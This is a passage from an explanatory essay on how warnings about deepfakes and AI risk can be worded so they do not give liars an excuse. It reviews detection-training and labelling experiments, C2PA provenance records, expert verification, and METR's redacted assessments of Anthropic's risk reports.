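The experiment also tested warnings about disinformation in general, not AI fakes, and took place before ChatGPT came out. Americans who read no article already averaged 5.6 out of 7 for concern, so the alarmist article had little room to raise it. People who have heard fewer warnings might react more strongly.

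### Training that improves detection

Lessons in spotting fakes have had better results than general warnings. In *Designing Effective Digital Literacy Interventions for Boosting Deepfake Discernment*, Geissler, Robertson and Feuerriegel (2025) tested five short lessons on about 1,200 Americans, then repeated the experiment with about 600 more. After the lesson, participants judged ten fake images and five genuine ones. The most successful lesson described common errors in AI images, with examples. Another turned the search for errors into a game with points and a timer.

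Geissler and colleagues report the percentages in the table. The d′ and c values come from the formulas above and are approximate because the calculation treats each group as one person.

| Group | Fakes spotted | Genuine images accepted | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment, no lesson | 61% | 84% | 1.28 | +0.35 |
| First experiment, illustrated lesson | 74% | 80% | 1.49 | +0.09 |
| Repeat, no lesson | 68% | 83% | 1.45 | +0.24 |
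| Repeat, illustrated lesson | 81% | 83% | 1.84 | +0.04 |
| Repeat, game | 78% | 75% | 1.43 | −0.05 |

The illustrated lesson improved discrimination both times. It also made people more suspicious, but only enough to move them from leaning towards "real" to nearly neutral. In the repeat experiment, people who played the game spotted more fakes than people who had no lesson, but they also rejected more genuine images, and their d′ was no higher. This almost exactly matches the imaginary example, where a warning changes only the threshold.

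The paper's conclusion that the lessons did not undermine trust in genuine images is therefore too optimistic, although the paper acknowledges that the game was an exception in the repeat experiment. For the illustrated lesson, the first experiment's margin of error includes a loss of up to nine percentage points on genuine images, but the repeat found almost no loss. Two weeks later, people who had taken the illustrated lesson were no longer significantly better at spotting fakes in the first experiment, but in the repeat they still were, by 78% to 69%.

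*Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination* (2026) reports that a training session helped professionals too, raising analysts' d′ by 0.36. An improvement of that size would take an unbiased person from 70% accuracy to about 76%. The analysts' bias shifted towards "fake" by only 0.12, which could be due to chance. The trainers showed them 50 AI images and seven genuine ones with flaws such as compression and poor focus, to teach them that a flaw does not prove an image is AI. This may be why the training made them more skilled without making them much more suspicious.

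### Labels on particular items

A label on a single image or video can reduce belief in a fake without a general warning that fakes are everywhere. *Labeling AI-generated media online* (Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues, 2025) tested labels in two experiments with 7,579 Americans. Each participant saw a social media post with an AI image that journalists or fact-checkers had found misleading. Labels lowered belief in the posts' claims by 0.21 standard deviations in one experiment and 0.25 in the other.

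The label's wording made some difference. A label that only identified the image as AI-generated reduced belief by 0.14 in the first experiment, compared with 0.27 for one that described it as altered, manipulated or fabricated. In the second experiment, a label combining "generated using artificial intelligence" with a warning that the image could mislead people reduced belief by 0.34. Labels that mentioned only AI hardly changed people's willingness to share the post. *How AI-Generated Content Shapes User Trust* similarly found that a label made videos seem less authentic but did not directly change trust or the intention to share them.

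Wittenberg and colleagues did not test genuine images, so their results can't show how mistakenly labelling one affects people's belief in it. They warn that if platforms label only some fakes, people may assume unlabelled ones are authentic.

A correct label does not fully remove a fake's influence. In the Bristol experiment with the council official, people who saw the deepfake labeled as a deepfake rated his guilt at 0.62 on average, compared with 2.14 among those who saw it without a warning. But people who watched a version in which noise covered the confession rated it at −0.29. In an earlier experiment with the same deepfake, 54% of those who accepted that it was fake still relied on it to conclude that he was guilty.

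*Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings* (Spearing, Norgard and colleagues, 2026) reports the same pattern in a larger experiment with 1,250 people in Britain. The deepfake showed a supposed witness accusing a local politician of a hit-and-run. A label reduced belief in the politician's guilt, but people who saw the labelled video still thought him guiltier than people who saw no video did.

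Some of this lingering belief may be reasonable. The official and the politician existed only in the researchers' stories, and participants may have assumed that the video was there to tell them what had happened. Clark and Lewandowsky accept that they can't rule this out. The label in the hit-and-run experiment also described the content only as "likely to be false", which leaves room for belief. Still, a politician who proves that a recording is fake may not fully recover their reputation.

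Falsely labelling a genuine video a deepfake could help a dishonest politician. When Clark and Lewandowsky put such a label on the genuine bribery video, the official's average guilt rating was 1.29, compared with 2.18 without a label. But in a later experiment, a false label on a genuine video of a vegan influencer confessing to eating meat made no significant difference. Falsely claiming that a video is fake may therefore work better in some cases than in others, even when the claim looks like an official notice.

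### As fakes improve

The most useful warnings in these experiments either were about a particular item or taught people what to look for. General reminders that deepfakes exist mostly added doubt, and Clark and Lewandowsky recommend against using such reminders at all. But someone has to identify a fake before it can be labeled, and teaching people to spot visible errors works only while fakes contain them.

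Those errors are disappearing. In *Synthetic Realities*, Sarfraz, Karim and Kim (2025) asked 87 people without professional experience of AI or video production to judge 36 short, silent clips, half of them genuine. Participants recognised 79% of the clips made by software that animated a still picture, but only 43% of those that Google's Veo 3 generated from a written description. They judged 36% of the genuine clips to be AI-generated. For Veo 3, those averages give a d′ of about 0.18, which is close to guessing, and clips from newer models may be even harder to spot.

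Sarfraz and colleagues also describe a general bias towards assuming videos are AI-generated. Their averages do not support this, because participants called about 47% of the clips AI when half of them were. Genuine nature footage was an exception, which participants called AI slightly more than half the time.

Viewers may be most suspicious of videos of people they don't know. *You Can't Spot a Deepfake?* (2026) found that participants could not reliably tell real videos from deepfakes, and that they rejected 28% of genuine clips of unfamiliar faces but only 10% of those of familiar ones. If the same is true outside the laboratory, a general warning about fakes puts an unknown witness who films a police beating at greater risk of being disbelieved than it does a president.

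Old advice can also mislead people about genuine material. The game that Geissler and colleagues tested included the hint that people in fake images often have missing, extra or merged fingers. The same rule misled viewers of Netanyahu's genuine press briefing. As AI programs get better at drawing hands, the rule will catch fewer fakes but will still wrongly flag odd frames of real footage. *Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits* (2026) calls detection "a moving target", since people may also learn new cues as they see more AI images.

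If people can no longer see any difference between fakes and genuine recordings, a warning to look harder can't help them tell the two apart. A warning can still help them decide how suspicious to be if it includes how common fakes are in a particular place, such as on anonymous accounts during an election. None of these experiments tested whether giving people such a figure protects their belief in genuine recordings. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch came closest with their balanced article about disinformation, but they measured attitudes and did not ask people to judge recordings.

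The experiments also leave open how much the effects of repeated warnings add up over months, and whether a warning helps a politician who falsely calls a genuine recording a deepfake. To test the second question, researchers could show everyone the same genuine recording, warn only some of them beforehand, and then have the politician either call it a deepfake or say nothing. If the denial helped the politician more among people who had been warned, that would be direct evidence that warnings increase the liar's dividend.

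## How to warn without supplying an excuse

General reminders that deepfakes exist mostly make people doubt all recordings, including genuine ones, but someone who knows of a real danger still has to warn people. Car recalls show that a warning can be frightening without supplying an excuse. When an American carmaker finds that some of its trucks can catch fire, the law requires it to tell the regulator which trucks may have the fault, roughly how many do, and how it will fix them. An owner who burns his truck for the insurance money can't blame the fault if his model isn't on the list.

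### What a warning should contain

A warning about AI should describe what a system can do, under what conditions and how often, and what it cannot do. For example, a mayor who wants to deny a genuine tape could cite a warning that software can copy anyone's voice. The warning would help her much less if it also gave the share of similar recordings that are fake, such as about 2 in 100.

A warning has to give a figure for what the listener wants to know. Digiday's *The rise of deepfakes poses a new trust challenge for publishers* cites a finding that traditional and news media distribute less than 1% of deepfakes. Someone watching the television news needs a different number, the share of news footage that is fake. Digiday also reports that Reporters Without Borders studied 100 journalists targeted by deepfakes in 27 countries over two years. That claim is clear and limited, but it doesn't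 show how likely any particular journalist is to be targeted.

People who issue warnings about an AI system should also state who remains responsible for its use. If a vendor says only that its hiring software makes unpredictable errors, an employer can repeat this to a rejected applicant as an excuse. The vendor should add that the employer chose the software and must be able to justify each rejection.

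A warning about fakes should include a way to check a disputed recording, because otherwise it leaves people with only doubt. Anyone who would profit if people believed their warning should disclose that and let outsiders test the claim. They should also say in advance what would show they were wrong, and by when.

Researchers have tested only some of this advice. *A Policy Playbook to Inoculate the Public Against AI Text Falsehoods* (Valenzuela and Herasimenka, 2026) summarises a review of 24 randomised trials with more than 33,000 participants. Reading a short explanation of how AI generates content and makes mistakes before seeing false material lowered the material's credibility by 0.17 to 0.43 standard deviations. The effects of labels varied widely, and a badly designed label could backfire. Because these figures measure belief in false material, they can't show how much of the improvement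 came from skill at spotting falsehoods and how much from general suspicion. Most of the trials took place in the United States and Western Europe.

| Advice | Support for it |
|---|---|
| Explain the errors AI makes, with examples | Experiments, though some lessons also made people more suspicious |
| Label a particular fake | Experiments, with effects that depend on the wording |
| Give people a way to check a disputed claim | One experiment, in which a fact-check cancelled a small gain from lying |
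| Say how common fakes are | Reasoning about probability, but no test of whether it protects belief in genuine recordings |
| Name who remains responsible | Inference from cases such as the NEH grants and England's exams |
| Disclose gains, allow outside tests, and say what would show the warning to be wrong | Inference from disputes over AI companies' claims |

### Rewriting "Soon nobody will know what is real"

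Suppose that a month before a state election, the head of a company that sells deepfake detectors tells a newspaper, "Soon nobody will know what is real." She doesn't say when, which recordings she means, or that her company sells detectors. Any candidate with an embarrassing tape can quote her to cast doubt on it.

She could have said this instead (all the figures are invented):

> Anyone with a minute of a candidate's recorded speech can now make a short audio clip that most listeners will take for the real voice. It is much harder to fake a rally that several strangers filmed from different places. At the last election, fact-checkers examined 240 recordings of candidates that somebody had called fake. They found 31 fake and 170 genuine, and could not decide about the other 39. Fakes are probably rarer among recordings that nobody has disputed. If a candidate says a recording is fake, listeners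 can ask where the candidate was that day and who else was there. They can also send the clip, or preferably the original file, to the state's fact-checking desk, which publishes its reasons. Candidates are still accountable for what they said, and so is anyone who makes or knowingly spreads a fake. My company sells software that detects cloned voices, so we earn more when people worry about them. Two universities have tested the software and published its mistakes. If fewer than 5% of the recordings that people dispute this year turn out to be fake, I will have exaggerated the problem, and I will say so.

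Between 13% and 29% of the disputed recordings were fake, depending on how many of the 39 undecided ones were genuine. An honest speaker has to give that range or the numbers behind it. A candidate can still say that his tape is one of the fakes, but a reporter can reply that most such claims at the last election were wrong and ask him for the names of people who were there.

The new version is about ten times the length of a headline, and a newspaper might print only its first sentence. She could prevent the worst misuse by putting the capability and the figure in the same sentence.

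### How a provenance record works

The fact-checking desk in this example would have an easier job if the recording came with a provenance record, meaning signed data attached to a file that shows where it came from and how it was edited. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), a group of technology and media organisations, publishes an open standard for such records. For a photograph, it works roughly like this:

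1. The camera computes a hash of the image, the same kind of short code that Anthropic published for its unreleased documents on software flaws.
2. It puts the hash in a "manifest" with other facts, such as the time and the type of device.
3. It signs the manifest with a secret key. A certificate from a recognised issuer links the key to the maker of the camera or software.
4. If someone crops the photograph in a program that supports the standard, the program adds a new signed manifest that describes the change and refers to the old one.
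5. A viewer's software recomputes the hash and checks the signature and certificate.

If somebody alters the picture without recording the change, the hash no longer matches. A forger can compute a new hash but cannot sign it without a key that viewers' software trusts.

The signature shows which device or program made the record and that nobody has changed the file since. It doesn't show that the scene was real, because a camera will also sign a photograph of a fake on a computer screen. Still, if the builder's phone had signed the recording of the bribe, the mayor could no longer say that someone had generated the file on a laptop. She would have to claim that someone had played a fake voice to the phone at that hour.

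### When the record is missing

Many recordings lose this information before anyone checks them. *TRIED* (anlen and Wojciak, 2025), a WITNESS guide to judging detection tools, explains that social networks and messaging apps compress what people upload and may rewrite the metadata. The information is also lost when someone films a screen. *Five Things 2025 Taught Us About AI Deception and Detection* (Wojciak and anlen, 2025) describes a video of an Israeli strike on Borhan Street in Tehran that reached experts as a recording of security-camera footage playing on a monitor. Even if the camera had signed the footage, the new recording would not have carried the signature. The C2PA standard allows for an invisible watermark that leads back to a stored copy of the record, but repeated copying can damage the watermark too.

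A missing record therefore says little about whether a recording is fake, at least while few genuine recordings have one. Let a be the share of genuine recordings that still carry a valid record when people see them, and assume that fakes never do. A missing record then multiplies the odds that a recording is fake by

1 / (1 − a).

An unsigned recording becomes more suspicious as more people adopt the standard. If 5% of genuine recordings are signed, a missing signature hardly changes the odds that a recording is fake. If 90% are signed, a missing signature raises those odds tenfold, so a 2% chance of being fake becomes 17%.

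That could hurt witnesses who can't safely sign their footage. Suppose a woman films police shooting at protesters in a country where they would arrest her for it. The standard doesn't require her name, and she can leave out the location, but the time and the details of her phone may be enough to identify her. If she removes those as well, the record proves very little. Once most phones sign their videos, a police spokesman could truthfully say that hers lacks the record that genuine videos usually have.

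She could give the original to a human rights group she trusts. The group could compare it with other footage and with the buildings in the street, then sign a copy in its own name. That would protect her as long as the group kept her identity secret, but viewers would have to trust the group instead of the camera. Anlen and Wojciak conclude that not everyone can use provenance standards, because of unequal access to technology and problems of trust, so people will still need detection tools.

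### What expert verification adds

Since March 2023 WITNESS has run the Deepfakes Rapid Response Force, which puts journalists, fact-checkers and human rights groups in touch with forensic experts. The experts run detection tools on suspicious recordings, look for other explanations and write up their reasons. Digital Watch's *Deepfakes for good or bad?* summarises a talk in which WITNESS's director, Sam Gregory, described three audio cases. In one, a politician encouraged lying to voters, and the recording proved to be real. In another, a politician had dismissed genuine recordings as AI. The experts could not determine whether the third was real. It was a walkie-talkie conversation in which a military leader called for the bombing of civilians.

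Experts are needed because detectors make mistakes that a person can recognise. In a court case against protesters in Georgia, a tool flagged a video as AI because someone had blurred parts of it and drawn a red circle around a key area. The experts saw that these were ordinary edits. A court that relied on the tool alone might have thrown out genuine evidence.

Many detectors also look for flaws in faces, so they are little use for footage of explosions or fires. Others do badly with languages missing from their training data, such as Khmer and Libyan Arabic. One team tested a recording that supposedly featured the Bolivian businessman Marcelo Claure by cloning his voice and comparing the clone with the recording. This method takes rare skills and plenty of genuine recordings of the speaker, which may not exist for someone less well known.

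Wojciak and anlen write that it is "far harder" to show that a recording is authentic than to show that it is fake. A single impossible detail can expose a fake, but finding none proves little. The people who most need help refuting a false claim of "deepfake" are therefore asking for the harder verdict, which experts sometimes can't give.

WITNESS also says that the mislabelling of genuine material as AI is rising even faster than AI manipulation. It gives no figures, so nobody can check this claim or use it to judge a particular denial. WITNESS could make its warning much more useful by publishing, each year, how many of the recordings it received were genuine, fake or undecided, and how many of the genuine ones someone had called AI. Those figures would cover only disputed recordings, but they would still be more reliable than a guess.

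### METR's assessment of Anthropic

An AI company's warning about its own models is harder to check than a video, because the company holds the evidence. In a public risk report from August 2026, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, though "not yet by a factor of 2". The evaluator METR could read a private version of the report.

*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's best estimate of the speed-up in the private version was just below 2. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but found it "plausible" that the true figure was above 2. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the private indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

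Anthropic's public statement was compatible with 1.97, but readers could not tell from it how close the company was to the threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that Anthropic's July models posed little risk of catastrophe, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. METR found that Anthropic had made a warning sign look less serious than the company's own evidence suggested, whereas critics usually accuse AI companies of exaggerating danger.

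According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR also made its own estimate after its team spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewing staff and studying internal data. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them. They guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the speed-up. In an informal poll, Anthropic's staff estimated, on average, that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their work. The team gave this poll little weight because quicker work on an experiment does not shorten the training run that follows.

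This comes close to the kind of warning recommended above. METR said what it had measured, how uncertain the results were and how they might be wrong. It also disclosed that Anthropic had let it use the company's models for free, and that one team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic.

Readers can't check the main conclusion of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR writes that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence its evaluators had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could "accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's co-founders, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check and said the details were commercially sensitive.

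Both reasons may be true. But information that would help a rival build dangerous AI faster would also help it take Anthropic's customers, so the company would want to hide it even if it saw no danger. The public can't tell which reason mattered more. Anthropic had a similar difficulty when it said that human researchers, not AI, had produced the gains in Mythos. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of that model's progress, quotes the company as saying that its most direct evidence for this was also what it was "least able to substantiate publicly".

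Two weeks before the November assessment, METR had published another review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). Anthropic could have vetoed the whole review but removed nothing. Those reviewers had seen only the company's internal risk report, whereas the November team saw training data and test scores for unreleased models. The deeper access let METR learn more, but much of it was too sensitive for Anthropic to let METR publish.

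METR kept the right to reveal that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on them. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers at least know what kind of material is missing. It would be better still if a second team, or a government body with the power to act, examined the same evidence. METR cannot punish anyone, and it acknowledges that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticises redactions. Even so, METR (2026) found in May that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because of weaknesses in a survey.

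Access alone is also not enough. In EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), Irene Solaiman, policy chief at the AI company Hugging Face, says that evaluators also need expertise and tests that others can repeat, but nobody outside Anthropic can repeat METR's interviews.

### The argument over publicity

Anthropic announced Mythos with its own figures and a list of famous partners, so the warning was easy to mistake for a product launch. In *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, Gary Marcus praised the company's "admirable restraint" in withholding the model, despite his doubts about the danger. He quoted a friend's view that outsiders can't tell real concern from fear used as marketing, and concluded that governments should oversee such releases.

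The computer scientist Cal Newport objects to this style of announcement, which he calls "doom trolling". In *Dear AI Companies*, he imagines Ford publishing a glossy paper saying that its pickup trucks might burst into flames, but that it can do nothing while less cautious carmakers exist. He argues that AI companies that believe their warnings should stop building the technology, and that those that don't believe them are frightening millions of people for money. He wants them to behave like normal consumer companies.

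Newport leaves out a third possibility, that a company believes the danger is real but thinks its rivals would continue if it stopped. That belief is convenient and may be wrong, but someone who holds it isn't lying. His remedy could also do harm, since a company that talked only about benefits might be hiding what it knew. One reader of his post made a similar point about fossil fuel companies, which concealed the risks of their products.

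The Ford example is more persuasive as a complaint about what companies do after they warn. A real carmaker would have to tell the regulator and repair the trucks, while an AI company that announces a danger can usually decide for itself what to do next.

Axios' *Behind the Curtain* offers one reason why these warnings sound suspicious even when sincere. The companies work with new models weeks before the public sees them, so they often describe something nobody else can observe. Anthropic could have reduced the suspicion by letting the British government's AI Security Institute publish its results first, and by stating prominently what the company stood to gain. It could hardly have said nothing, because some fifty organisations were using Mythos and the news would probably have leaked, making the company look as if it had been hiding something.

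### Objections to this advice

A precise warning may help wrongdoers. Anlen and Wojciak write that loud background music made it hard for experts to analyse a recording attributed to Georgia's president, and a forger who reads this will know to add music. But fact-checkers also need to know this, or they will trust a detector's result on a noisy clip. The forger could also have found it out by trying a few detectors. Instructions for exploiting a software flaw are different, because a criminal can use them at once. It makes sense to withhold them until the software's maker has fixed the flaw, while still publishing how many flaws there are and how serious they are.

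Demands for detail could also discourage companies from looking for risks at all. According to PulseAugur's machine-written summary of a METR note, METR acknowledges this drawback, and companies could share sensitive findings only with governments or trusted intermediaries. That would weaken the incentive to stay ignorant but not remove it, so a law would also have to require companies to test for risks.

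People may also ignore careful warnings. Axios reports that when Jacob Coxon resigned after four months as a researcher at Anthropic and accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives", his warning drew 142 million views on X, and members of Congress from both parties called for action. Few carefully qualified reports get that much attention. In Jungherr and Rauchfleisch's experiment, the balanced article also made readers much less worried about made-up news, which is a problem if the danger is large.

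But a warning can be both blunt and specific. The head of Anthropic's alignment research responded to Coxon by putting the chance that AI kills humanity in the next decade at more than 10%. His warning would have been more useful if he had also said what evidence would lower his estimate, because nobody can test it by waiting for the outcome.

The hardest objection to answer is that liars will find excuses whatever anyone says about AI. In the American experiments on politicians' denials, a plain "I never said that" worked nearly as well as a reply that mentioned misinformation. Better-worded warnings may therefore take away only a small part of what a liar gains. Funding people who can check recordings quickly would probably achieve more, because they can expose a plain denial as well as a false claim about AI. In September WITNESS announced a regional version of its response force that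 brings together Brazilian fact-checkers and forensic experts for the country's October 2026 election. If it publishes how many recordings it checked, how long each took and how many it could not reach a decision on, other countries can judge whether to copy it.
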